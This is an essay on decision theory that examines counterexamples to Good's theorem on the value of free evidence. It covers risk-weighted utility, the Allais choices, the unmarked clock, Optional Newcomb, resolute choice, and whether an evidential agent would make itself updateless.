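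A more permissive rule excludes an option only if every member thinks some other option is better. After either report, this rule allows the committee to bet or decline, so no member can predict what it will do. For the member who is certain of X, hearing the report could be worth $0.30, $0.10, nothing or −$0.20, depending on what the committee chooses. Bradley and Steele prove that this rule never requires an agent to avoid free evidence, because Good's theorem guarantees that each member's range of possible values for looking includes one at least as high as the value of not looking. But the rule sometimes permits paying to avoid evidence, and they think no plausible rule for imprecise credences does better.

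Their result assumes that the agent chooses one act at a time and predicts what it will do later. If the agent can choose whole policies, the same rule does better. Every member values looking and then betting whatever the report says at $0.10, and so prefers it to paying a fee and betting blind. The rule therefore forbids paying. It also forbids the policy of never betting, but the updating committee can still end up never betting, because the rule permits it to decline after each report.

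### Risk-weighted utility

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory lets a rational agent care about how its possible outcomes are spread out, as well as about their average. Buchak showed that such an agent sometimes refuses free evidence. Suppose an act's possible utilities, from worst to best, are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. Its risk-weighted value is

u₁ + Σᵢ₌₂ r(P(at least uᵢ)) · (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁).

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less, so the agent is risk-averse.

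Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, gives an example with r(p) = p² and two lotteries.

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious lottery | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bold lottery | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The cautious lottery is worth (1/2)² + (1/6)², about 0.28, and the bold one is worth −1 + (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)², about 0.14, so without more information the agent takes the cautious lottery.

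Suppose the agent can learn whether state 3 holds before it chooses. If state 3 holds, both lotteries pay nothing. If it doesn't, the cautious lottery is worth 1 + (1/3)², about 1.11, and the bold one is worth −1 + 5 × (2/3)², about 1.22. Ruling out state 3 doubles the probability of winning 4, which quadruples the weight the agent gives it. The agent therefore switches to the bold lottery in the only case where its choice matters. Looking first thus gives it the bold lottery's outcomes in every state. Beforehand, it values those outcomes at 0.14, less than the cautious lottery, so it prefers not to look.

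An agent that chose policies would look and then take the cautious lottery, worth 0.28, whatever it saw. Looking would neither help nor harm it.

Ahmed and Salow reach a similar result without Buchak's formula, using choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. A fair lottery draws one ticket from 100, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
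|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Option B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Option C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Option D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, but they also prefer D to C because D guarantees a million. Suppose that before each choice they can learn whether the ticket is above 11. If it is, the two options on offer pay the same. If it isn't, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D. Someone who would then take the chance of five million would take it in both choices, although they now prefer D to C. Someone who would take the certain million would choose B, although they now prefer A. So in at least one of the two choices, learning this makes them willing to take an option they now reject, and they get nothing in return.

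These preferences violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that when two options have the same outcome in some event, that outcome shouldn't affect which option is better. Ahmed and Salow explain the violation by comparing the agent to a government that dislikes inequality. If the government chose the best tax system for each state separately, it would overlook inequality between states. A risk-averse agent likewise cares how its outcomes are spread across everything it might learn, but once it has learned one thing, it no longer considers the other possibilities. The policy-level proof still applies, because it doesn't require a policy's value to be a sum of separate values for each result. An agent that prefers D to C can plan to take D whatever it learns.

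Ahmed and Salow mention a defence of such refusals, which they credit partly to Buchak. The defence is that evidence can mislead, and a risk-averse agent may reasonably want to avoid being misled. This is a reason not to let the evidence change its choice, but an agent that can keep to D after seeing the evidence doesn't have to avoid it.

### The unmarked clock

Ahmed and Salow's other counterexample involves an ordinary expected utility maximiser with exact credences. A clock has one hand and no markings, and the hand is equally likely to point in any of 60 directions, numbered from 0 to 59. The agent can tell by looking where the hand points, but only to within one place. If the hand is at 52, the agent learns only that it is at 51, 52 or 53.

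A bookmaker sells two tickets for $0.60 each. ODD pays $1 if the hand points to an odd number, and EVEN pays $1 if it points to an even one. Without looking, the agent values each ticket at $0.50 and buys neither. If it looks when the hand is at 52, two of the three positions it can't rule out are odd, so ODD now seems worth about $0.67. The agent buys it and loses $0.60. Wherever the hand is, the agent buys the losing ticket, because the neighbours of an even number are odd and vice versa. Looking therefore leads to a sure loss of $0.60, and the agent knows this in advance.

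An agent that has narrowed the position down to 51, 52 or 53 can't work out that the hand must be at 52, because it doesn't know that this is exactly what it has learned. For all it knows, the hand is at 53 and it has learned "52, 53 or 54". Good's proof assumes that the things an agent might learn exclude one another, but these overlap. They also violate Skyrms's weaker condition, which requires the agent's credence in "odd" to be ⅔ on the supposition that its later credence will be ⅔. Here it is zero, because the agent becomes ⅔ confident of "odd" only when the hand is at an even number.

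Some philosophers will object that we can always tell what our evidence is. Ahmed and Salow don't try to settle this, but they argue that advice as obvious as "look before you leap" shouldn't depend on a disputed theory of perception. Another objection is that a glance would make the agent most confident in the middle position. If the agent gave 52 a probability of 0.8 and each neighbour 0.1, it would buy EVEN, and looking would be worthwhile. Ahmed and Salow reply that the problem returns, with suitable ticket prices, whenever each neighbour gets more than 0.25. For example, with 0.3 for each neighbour, the agent would still buy the losing ticket at a price of $0.55.

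They also consider the objection that an agent can't act on credences if it doesn't know what they are. They answer it with a variant in which the agent gets a slightly longer look when the hand is at an odd number. This look is long enough to identify the position, but the agent can't tell that it had extra time. It then buys ODD whatever it sees, and always knows that it prefers to do so. This policy loses $0.10 on average by the agent's prior, so the agent should still refuse to look.

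In both versions, an agent that chooses policies can look and still buy nothing, and it can follow this policy without knowing what it has learned. In the original version, a better policy would be to buy ODD if the middle of the range is odd and EVEN if it is even, which would win $0.40 every time. But the agent may not be able to follow that policy, because it can't tell which number is in the middle. In that case, choosing a policy protects it from the loss but gives it no benefit from looking.

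### Making an act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow conclude that "look before you leap" is not a truism. They replace it with Conditionality, the principle that an agent should make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it freely can. This is the principle behind the computer that bets on Eclipse only if the champion rides.

"Depend" here includes doing the same thing whatever the answer, which is a constant policy. Ahmed and Salow's proof is therefore close to the policy-level one. It assumes only that the agent's preferences are orderly enough to represent with numbers. Risk-weighted utility theory meets this requirement even though it violates independence.

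Ahmed and Salow then show that Good's theorem follows from Conditionality if two further assumptions hold:

- Every observation gives the complete answer to some question.
- Choosing an act after learning the answer leads to the same outcome as choosing in advance how the act will depend on it.

The clock violates the first assumption. The Allais choices and Optional Newcomb both violate the second. In Optional Newcomb, the evidential agent would choose in advance to take one box whatever the answer, but it takes both once it knows the answer. An agent that chooses a policy and keeps to it satisfies the second assumption.

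Conditionality is safer than policy choice because it doesn't require the agent to see the answer. An agent that looks must keep to its policy even if what it learns makes another act seem better, whereas a computer programmed in advance will place the bet. But the formal version of Conditionality treats an act and the policy of always doing that act as the same option, so it assumes that making the act depend on the answer isn't itself bad news. That assumption fails for an EDT agent for whom signing up for a genetic test is a sign of disease, so Conditionality can't reassure that agent.

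Ye defends the principle that more evidence is at least as good as less if both are free and the agent is certain to follow whichever available plan is best by its initial view. Ye intends it to be acceptable both to people who think evidence can be as opaque as the clock's and to those who reject independence.

The principle also covers choices between two sources of information. With a perfect weather forecast, a person can carry an umbrella on exactly the days when it rains. If they follow a forecast that is right 70% of the time on both wet and dry days, they will carry it on 70% of wet days and 30% of dry ones. Someone with the perfect forecast could produce the same pattern by acting against it on a random 30% of days, but someone with only the weaker forecast couldn't match the perfect one. Ye proves that, in general, a more informative observation allows every such pattern of action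 that a less informative one allows.

Ye sets aside cases in which acts and states are dependent, so the argument doesn't cover Newcomb's problem. The principle also applies only to agents certain to keep to the best plan. The worst-case chooser and the risk-averse agent described above know that they will choose afresh after looking, so the principle doesn't require them to look.

### Doubting one's own updating

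An agent may also fear that it will reason badly. Good's agents are certain that they will conditionalize, but Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that rational people shouldn't be certain of this. Whether someone will conditionalize is an empirical matter, and psychologists have found many ways people fail to do so. Even a person who always conditionalizes can have good reason to doubt that they will next time.

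In Neth's example, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can decline to bet on the second toss or bet on either side, winning $1 if right and losing $2 if wrong. Each bet is worth −$0.50, so she declines. She could learn the result of the first toss before deciding, but she thinks there is a probability ε that she would then commit the gambler's fallacy. After seeing heads, for example, she would become 90% confident of tails, value a bet on tails at $0.70, and take it. By her present credences, learning the result is worth −ε/2 dollars, so she refuses to look.

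The first toss could not have helped Ann, but Neth's second example shows that she may refuse relevant information too. The coin now has an unknown bias, and whichever side comes up first has a probability of ⅔ of coming up again. Ann can make a small bet that wins or loses $1, or a large one that wins $2 or loses $10. If she updates correctly, she makes a small bet on the side that came up, worth about $0.33. If she overreacts, she makes the large bet, worth −$2 by her present credences. Learning is then worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if the probability of overreacting is more than 1/7. (Neth assumes that an overreaction makes her 90% confident. At exactly that level the two bets tie, so she needs to be slightly more confident to prefer the large one.)

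Neth proves that if an agent has any doubt that they will conditionalize, free information is harmful in some possible decision problem. The proof assumes that, given the evidence, the agent's mistakes in updating are unrelated to which act is actually best. Under the same assumption, such doubt can never make information more valuable.

Neth thinks these results weaken the common objection that theories such as Buchak's recommend refusing free information, since expected utility theory recommends this too if the agent isn't sure how it will update. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Ann fears making a mistake, while a risk-averse agent expects to refuse information even if it follows its theory perfectly.

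As Neth describes her, Ann is certain that she will act on whatever credences she ends up with, so if she doubts how she will update, she also doubts that she will keep to a plan. An agent that chooses policies can have the first doubt without the second. If Ann decides beforehand to decline, whatever the first toss shows, the gambler's fallacy may change her beliefs about the second toss, but she loses nothing as long as she still declines. In the second example, she can plan to make a small bet on whichever side comes up first. To follow this plan, she only has to recognise heads or tails and remember what she decided.

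She may still doubt that she will follow the plan. If there is a probability ε that she will see the first toss, forget her plan and make the large bet, learning is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, as before, and she should refuse to look if ε is above 1/7. A policy therefore protects her from bad updating only as far as her actions don't depend on her updated beliefs. Neth suggests that people may reasonably avoid medical tests because they fear reading too much into a small change within the normal range. Someone with that fear could decide in advance to do nothing unless the result falls outside the range. But if she expected to panic and demand more tests anyway, she would still have a reason to skip the test.

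## Can an agent look and then keep to the plan it made before?

Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore an observation can mean either that an agent need not find out a fact or that it can find out the fact and not let its act depend on it. Once the agent has looked, only the second is possible. The second is also harder, because an agent that has looked may clearly see a reason to change its act, while an ignorant agent sees none.

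The difference doesn't matter for Good's agents. An agent that checks the jockey and then bets does so because betting is still its best act. The policy of always betting sets a minimum for the value of looking, but the agent never has to follow it against its own judgment. In Optional Newcomb, the agent does have to act against its judgment to keep to its plan. After seeing what is in the opaque box, it must take only that box while believing that it would get $1,000 more by taking both.

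An agent that has looked can still keep to its earlier plan. Gauthier and Parfit agree on this, though they disagree about whether it would be rational. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that being rational doesn't limit what a person can do, since an act is possible for her if she would do it, or at least might, given sufficient reason. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, holds that we could have acted otherwise, in the relevant sense, if nothing but our desires or dispositions stopped us. In this sense an agent can always ignore what it has learned, but it is much less clear that an agent that has updated would ever have good reason to.

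### Three ways through the decision tree

Here is Optional Newcomb as a decision tree, with the $1 fee included.

```
First choice
 |-- Pay $1 and don't look
 |     |-- One box ......... $999,999 if full, -$1 if empty
 |     `-- Both boxes ...... $1,000,999 if full, $999 if empty
 `-- Look
       |-- Box is full
       |     |-- One box ........ $1,000,000
       |     `-- Both boxes ..... $1,001,000
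       `-- Box is empty
             |-- One box ........ $0
             `-- Both boxes ..... $1,000
```

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling such a sequence of choices. A naive chooser picks the plan that would be best if carried out, takes the first step, and then chooses afresh at the next point. A sophisticated chooser starts from the end of the decision tree, predicts what it will do at each later point, and considers only plans it would actually follow. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and carries it out.

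The table shows what happens when an evidential agent chooses in each of these ways and the predictor is right 99% of the time. It leaves out plans that respond to the contents of the box, because their value depends on the prediction rule.

| Chooser | Plan at the start | What it does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Look, then take one box | Looks, then takes both | $11,000 |
| Sophisticated | Pay, then take one box | Pays, then takes one box | $989,999 |
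| Resolute | Look, then take one box | Looks, then takes one box | $990,000 |

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it adopts a plan, starts to follow it and later abandons it. Only the naive chooser does this, and it is willing to look. The sophisticated chooser is consistent but pays to avoid looking, so dynamic inconsistency can't explain evidence avoidance. After looking, both choosers rank acts differently from how they ranked plans before. The naive chooser loses money because it doesn't foresee this change, while the sophisticated chooser expects it and therefore pays the fee.

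The same pattern appears in a betting case that Arntzenius devised and Meacham discusses. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win that bet. Without this information, a bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70.

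An evidential agent prefers to bet on the Red Sox whether it hears that it will win or lose, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing one loses less. A naive agent therefore listens, always bets on the Red Sox, and can expect to be $7 down after ten games. A sophisticated agent would pay up to $1.40 a game not to hear the prediction. A resolute agent listens, bets on the Yankees anyway, and can expect to be $7 ahead. A causal agent does equally well, because it treats the prediction as irrelevant to who wins the game. Nobody in this case rewards or punishes the agent for its dispositions, so the problem doesn't depend on a predictor who hands out money.

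### Does the agent just need a way to commit itself?

Suppose the experimenters in Optional Newcomb also offer the agent a machine that will take only the opaque box for it and can't be stopped. An ordinary evidential agent that updates would switch on the machine and then look. It values this at $990,000, so it would pay almost $1 for the machine rather than pay $1 to stay ignorant. If it couldn't pay to stay ignorant, it would pay up to $979,000 for the machine.

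The policy-level result may be trivial. The proof compares the value of acting without looking to the value of looking and then following a policy. An opponent can say that assuming the agent will follow the policy gives it a free commitment device, and that any agent with such a device can look safely, including the worst-case chooser and the risk-averse agent. If so, the proof shows how useful commitment is, but gives no reason to prefer an updateless agent to an ordinary one with a commitment device.

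Commitment devices don't help in every case. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* notes that an evidential agent can commit itself in advance only if, before it learns the crucial fact, it fully understands the situation and has a chance to commit. The homeowner in XOR Blackmail may never have thought about such letters until one arrives. But an agent that is deciding whether to look hasn't yet learned the fact, so it still has time to commit if it has the means. The triviality objection is therefore strongest for information that the agent can refuse, which is the kind Good's theorem is about.

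### Two senses of binding

The objection conflates two senses in which Meacham says an agent can bind itself. In the first, the agent has an extra act at every point in the decision tree for each complete strategy, and that act takes it straight to wherever the strategy would have led. The machine is an option of this kind. In the second, the agent has no extra options but has the resolve to always carry out its plans.

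Extra resolve doesn't help an agent that follows a standard decision theory at every step. If its plan agrees with the theory at every step, the agent would have done the same things without the resolve. If the plan conflicts with the theory at some step, an agent that carries it out isn't following the theory.

The policy "look, then take one box" uses only branches that are already in the tree, so the policy-level proof doesn't assume extra options. It does assume that the agent will take one box when the time comes, and an agent that applies ordinary EDT at that point won't. The opponent is right that this is a substantial assumption. An ordinary EDT agent can meet it only if somebody changes the problem by adding a machine. An updateless agent meets it by following a different rule at the second choice, so that rule needs a defence.

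### The Binding Principle

A defender of ordinary EDT could reply that the rule need not change, because the problem is the missing machine. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) gives this kind of defence for causal agents. In its main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10.

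Eve is sure that taking one piece won't affect whether she takes any other. If she takes only finitely many others, one more does no harm. If she takes infinitely many, she is leaving anyway and might as well have the extra piece. So she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, although she could have had nearly the whole apple and stayed.

If Eve could bind herself to take the first million pieces and no more, she would be fine. An ordinary plan to stop there won't help, because she will have the same reason to take the next piece as she had to take all the others. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if Eve cannot bind herself, rationality requires her to get herself expelled. They say that such agents are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They also deny that a sequence of choices can be irrational when each choice in it is rational, because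 people face particular decisions at particular times and a rule about whole sequences could not motivate them.

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* makes the example look more troubling by comparing Eve's position to having intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone could take Eve's money through a series of trades, even though her preferences have no obvious defect.

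This defence relies on a general claim, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, that bad results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. The three philosophers did not state the principle in the paper, but they confirmed to Meacham that it captures their position. Under this principle, paying in Optional Newcomb and losing on the Red Sox would not count against EDT, since an evidential agent with the right machine would do neither.

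Meacham rejects the principle and supports his case with an older dispute about a problem called Death in Damascus. A man must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting for him there. As soon as a causal agent settles on one city, it expects Death to be there and prefers the other. Some defenders of CDT point out that this instability disappears if the man can let a coin decide. But the coin helps him only if Death can't predict how it will land, in which case it raises his chance of survival from almost nothing to 50%. A man with such a coin faces a different problem, so his better odds don't show that CDT handles the original one well. Omniscience would also improve his odds, but that wouldn't excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

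A machine that binds the agent to its plan also changes the problem by adding options. Meacham would excuse a theory for reaching a bad result if no rule could avoid that result without binding, but his own cohesive decision theory does avoid it without binding.

This seems right as a reply to the Binding Principle. Paying for ignorance counts against ordinary EDT, since another rule gets the agent through the same tree without the fee. But it doesn't show that the other rule is better overall. That rule avoids the strange result of paying not to see what is in a box, but it has the strange result of leaving behind $1,000 that the agent can see and could take. Meacham lists leaving the $1,000 among his theory's counterintuitive consequences, and allows that some form of standard decision theory may still be the most plausible option overall.

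### Is having made a plan a reason to carry it out?

Early decision theorists thought they could reduce any sequence of decisions to a single choice among strategies. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, this view "now has few adherents". In the updateless reply to the triviality objection, carrying out the best policy is rational in itself, and the agent needs no device to make it follow through. This reply revives part of the early view.

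Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. As *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* explains his view, the agent first deliberates to form a rule that guides its later choices and shapes its later preferences. The later self has an incentive to follow the rule where resolute choice gives the best outcome. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* quotes his remark that weakness of will can be a "sign of imperfect rationality". A resolute chooser treats its later choice as something it can settle now, while a sophisticated chooser treats it as a fact to plan around, like the contents of the box.

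Gauthier reaches a similar view by asking when people can make sincere promises, which he calls "assurances". Suppose you and I are farmers who would both do better if we harvested together. My crops are ready next week and yours a week later. You will help me only if you expect me to help you in return, and you are good at telling whether I mean what I say. I am retiring to Florida after my harvest, so I'll have nothing to gain from helping you. If I always do whatever will be best for me from that moment on, I know now that I won't help. So I can't sincerely assure you that I will, and we both harvest alone.

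Gauthier concludes that I have misunderstood my reasons. The best course of action I can choose is to give the assurance and then honour it, and I have a reason to help you because helping is part of that course. It would be even better for me to give a sincere assurance and then break it. I could end up doing that, but I can't *choose* it as a course of action, because an assurance I already intend to break isn't sincere.

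The evidential agent can say something similar in Optional Newcomb. An agent that looked and took both boxes when the predictor had expected it to take one would get $1,001,000. But the agent can't expect this from any plan, because the predictor will very probably foresee a plan to take both. Among the plans that don't respond to the contents, looking and taking one box is the best. Gauthier's account also explains why the sophisticated chooser never adopts that plan. An agent that believes it is rational, and believes that taking one box after looking would be irrational, can't seriously intend to do so. More willpower wouldn't help, because the agent would still not believe that taking one box is rational.

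The comparison is imperfect, because my assurance causes you to help me, while a plan the agent makes after the prediction can't put money in the box. A causal decision theorist could therefore accept everything Gauthier says about the harvest and still take both boxes.

An updateless agent, unlike a resolute one, also needs no earlier plan. This makes no difference when the information can be refused, since a resolute agent can always make a plan before it looks. When the information can't be refused, a resolute agent may have no plan to keep. A resolute homeowner who has never imagined a blackmail letter hasn't resolved to ignore one, but an updateless homeowner will still refuse to pay.

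### The orthodox answer

Parfit thinks Gauthier confuses having a reason to acquire a disposition with having a reason to act on it. He says it could be "rational to cause ourselves to have it, but be irrational to act upon it". On this view, an agent in Optional Newcomb has good reason to want to be someone who takes one box after looking. But once it has looked, taking one box still costs it $1,000, and the benefits of having the disposition don't make the act rational. Parfit agrees with Gauthier that we should try to acquire such dispositions. If we could acquire them only by coming to believe that the acts are rational, we might have a practical reason to want that belief, but this would not be evidence that the belief is true.

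He credits a sharper version of this point to Shelly Kagan. Suppose we argue for Gauthier's view on the ground that we should adopt it according to the standard theory of self-interest. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two conflict. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what we should believe according to it. The same objection applies to an updateless theory whose only support is that, before looking, the agent should adopt it according to ordinary EDT. Its defender has to argue directly that we should judge an act from the prior standpoint, which the orthodox side denies.

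In one of Parfit's examples, taken from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats are useless. It works, but while he is drugged he beats his children because he loves them. Gauthier's view implies that the beatings are rational, since they come from a disposition that it was good to have. This is a serious problem for a view that evaluates dispositions, but less so for one that evaluates policies. Parfit stipulates that seeing the man take the drug convinces the robber, whatever the man does afterwards. A policy of taking the drug and not beating the children would therefore be better, so the policy view doesn't count the beatings as rational.

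His other main example is harder to answer. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide their intentions. One starts making threats to enslave the other, who responds by becoming disposed to ignore all threats. This will probably work, since there is no point in threatening someone who ignores threats. But in a momentary lapse, the first person threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Does rationality require the second person to refuse and die?

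Gauthier at first said yes. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. Parfit argues that this condition is too weak. If the disposition had once saved a person's life, acquiring it would still have made his life go better, so he would have to die for a coconut even if rescuers had just landed on the beach. Parfit suggests that Gauthier should consider only whether it is good to have the disposition now. But then it would be rational to break a promise as soon as the promise had served its purpose.

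These three versions give different advice in Optional Newcomb. Suppose the agent had already become disposed to take one box when the predictor made its prediction, so that its disposition could influence what is in the box.

| When it is rational to act on the disposition | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Value of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| If acquiring it was a good bet | One box | One box | $990,000 |
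| If acquiring it has turned out well | One box | Both boxes | $990,010 or $10,990 |
| If having it is still useful | Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |

The second policy has two possible values because the prediction may or may not depend on what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. The third is what an updating agent does, and an agent that expects to follow it will pay not to look. Only the first makes looking safe under every prediction rule considered here, and Gauthier gave up that version because of the coconut example.

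## Would an evidential agent make itself updateless?

An agent that can rewrite its own program doesn't need the experimenters to offer it a machine that takes one box. If the predictor in Optional Newcomb foresees rewriting as accurately as it foresees the agent's other actions, an evidential agent can save the $1 fee by rewriting itself to look and then take one box. If EDT recommended giving up updating in general, its defenders could treat evidence avoidance as a fault that the theory corrects by its own standards.

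### A blanket precommitment

*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, a forum post defending ordinary EDT, gives an early version of this idea. Critics object that evidential agents are inconsistent over time, and the post replies that these agents can commit themselves in advance, for example to paying in counterfactual mugging. It concludes that an EDT agent able to modify itself should make a "blanket precommitment" covering all such problems. The change has to be good news when the agent makes it, even if the acts it leads to are bad news later. According to the post, the result might be equivalent to an updateless agent, and a designer could leave an AI to make the change by itself.

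The discussion under the post includes a less attractive precommitment. A vaccine lowers the risk of infection from 11% to 9% in one group and from 40% to 30% in another, but people in the high-risk group are much more likely to get vaccinated. With one commenter's figures, 26.9% of vaccinated people catch the infection, compared with 14.7% of unvaccinated people. A parent who goes by these overall rates will refuse the vaccine if they don't know their child's group, but would accept it after learning the group, whichever it was. One reply defends refusing if the statistics are all the parent knows, and adds that the parent should commit to refusing even after learning the group.

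The commenter who supplied the figures objects that they come from people who chose for themselves. If 80% of children are in the low-risk group, and the parent's decision is no evidence of which group this child is in, the risk is 13.2% with the vaccine and 16.8% without it. EDT then recommends the vaccine whether or not the parent knows the group. That seems right, but a parent who had already made the commitment would still be bound to the wrong choice. The kind of agent an evidential agent turns itself into therefore depends on the correlations it believes in at the time.

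### Staying updateless and becoming updateless

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove in *Understanding Trust* that an agent already using UDT1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that compares whole policies, has no reason to change. They let a policy include acts that rewrite the agent's program. Every such policy has a counterpart in which the agent only pretends to rewrite itself and then does whatever the rewritten program would have done. The proof assumes "Policy Fairness", meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, so a policy that includes rewriting is worth no more than its counterpart.

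Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never really has to trust a later self. UDT1, which chooses one output at a time, may have reason to rewrite itself as UDT1.1 if its outputs are badly coordinated. A proof that updateless agents remain updateless doesn't show that an EDT agent would become one.

Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, argues that it would not, at least on the most natural reading of "updateless EDT". He sets aside cases in which agents predict each other. Two similar agents, Alice and Bob, might cooperate because each takes its own choice as a sign of what the other will do. They might also cooperate because each expects the other to predict its choice and respond. Finnveden's "no prediction" assumption excludes the second kind of cooperation. It requires that, for any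 two acts X and Y open to Alice,

P_A(O | Alice does X) = P_A(O | Alice does Y),

where P_A is Alice's prior and O is anything Bob could observe other than his own choice and its effects. Finnveden also assumes that agents' choices are correlated only because the agents might be following similar algorithms.

### Alice deploys the defector

In Finnveden's example, Alice and Bob each choose one of two programs to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. A program can cooperate, which costs its owner $1 and gives the other owner $10, or defect, which does nothing. One program always defects. The other, which Finnveden calls UEDT, uses its owner's prior to calculate the owner's expected utility given each act, and picks the act with the higher expected utility.

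Alice is almost certain that her UEDT program and Bob's would act alike. She thinks Bob has a 50% chance of deploying UEDT and a 50% chance of deploying the defector. Her choice of program gives her no evidence about which one he will deploy or what it will do.

If Alice deploys UEDT, it will cooperate. It values cooperating at 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and defecting at about nothing, because if it defected, Bob's UEDT would almost certainly defect too. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* also concludes that UEDT cooperates with a sufficiently similar agent.

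Alice can foresee all this, and she expects Bob's UEDT to cooperate for the same reason. So she thinks she has about a 50% chance of receiving $10, whichever program she deploys.

- Deploy UEDT: 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4
- Deploy the defector: 0.5 × $10 = $5

So Alice deploys the defector. If Bob reasons the same way, they both get nothing, although two UEDT programs would have earned them $9 each.

Alice's beliefs violate Policy Fairness because she expects defecting to be worth $5 if she builds it into the program but about nothing if UEDT chooses it, even though the outward behaviour is the same. The stability proof for updateless agents therefore doesn't apply.

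The policy-level proof about free information still applies if looking is neutral by Alice's calculation, because she could always deploy a program that looks and ignores what it sees. So the successor that EDT chooses can be safe from evidence avoidance without being UEDT.

### Whose correlations count?

Finnveden expects the example to generalise. He thinks the successor would try to benefit the agents its parent was correlated with when the parent chose it, and would ignore any new correlations of its own. It would also look for evidence about who those agents were, and change whom it helped based on what it found.

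He measures how strongly Alice's act is evidence about Bob's by

d_A(B | A) = P_A(Bob does x′ | Alice does x) − P_A(Bob does x′ | Alice does y),

where x′ is Bob's counterpart of x. He calls this Alice's acausal influence on Bob, although nothing she does has any effect on him. "Influence" has this sense from here on.

Suppose Alice looks at some evidence and later decides whether to help Bob. If she updates in the ordinary way, she asks how strongly her later decision is evidence about what he does. But when she chose to look, she cared about how strongly that earlier choice was evidence about what he does. If she could design her later self, she would have it use the new evidence to better estimate the correlation between her earlier choice and Bob's action. Her later self would still update on what it learned, but about her earlier position rather than its own.

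### Three agents and their buttons

Influence can be one-way. If Alice has already seen good evidence of what Carol did, she can't have much influence on Carol, but Carol may still have influence on her. In Finnveden's next example, Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob on Carol, and Carol on Alice, with no influence in the other direction. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others.

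If Alice sends money to Bob, whom she can influence, this is a sign that Bob will send money to Carol, whom he can influence, so Alice just loses $1. If she instead sends money to Carol, who can influence her, this is a sign that Bob will send money to Alice, who can influence him. Sending money to Carol is therefore worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to Alice, and each agent does best by helping the one who can influence it.

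Each agent can now press any of three information buttons for $0.10 each. Button *a* shows whether Alice has full influence on Bob or none. Button *b* shows the same for Bob's influence on Carol, and button *c* for Carol's influence on Alice. Each influence is equally likely to be full or none, independently of the others. In the simplest interpretation, a button shows whether two agents use similar algorithms. The agents commit to complete policies before pressing any buttons.

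| Alice's policy | Expected payment to Carol | Expected receipts due to her influence | Value before button cost | Value after button cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send money to Carol regardless | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Send only if Alice influences Bob (*a*) | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.25 | $0.15 |
| Send only if Carol influences Alice (*c*) | $0.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 | $0.90 |

The second policy saves Alice $0.50 on average but gives up $0.75. The saving comes from not sending Carol a dollar when Alice has no influence on Bob, which would seem a waste because she only sends the money in order to influence him. But if Alice adopts this condition, her influence leads Bob to adopt the matching one, and he sends her money only if *he* influences Carol. Alice then gets money through her influence only when she influences Bob and he influences Carol, which has a probability of 0.25.

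Under the third policy, Bob's matching condition is that Alice influences *him*. If she does, he follows her policy and sends the money. If she doesn't, his policy was never within her influence. Alice therefore still expects $1.50 from Bob, but pays Carol only half the time:

0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 − $0.10 = $0.90.

So Alice should find out who can influence her, but she has no reason to find out whom she can influence. If she added the second condition to the third policy and sent money only when both answers were yes, the policy's value before button costs would fall from $1.00 to $0.50. Finnveden calls his conclusion "quite wild" and says he is still puzzled by it.

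Alice's policy gets worse only if she uses the answer to button *a*. If the button were free, she could press it and send Carol the money whatever it showed. Bob's matching policy would be to press *b* and send Alice the money regardless, so looking would still be worth $0.50. The constant policy protects her, as it does in the policy-level proof. But if she knew that she and the others would each act on what they learned about their own influence, she would pay up to $0.25 to avoid pressing a free button.

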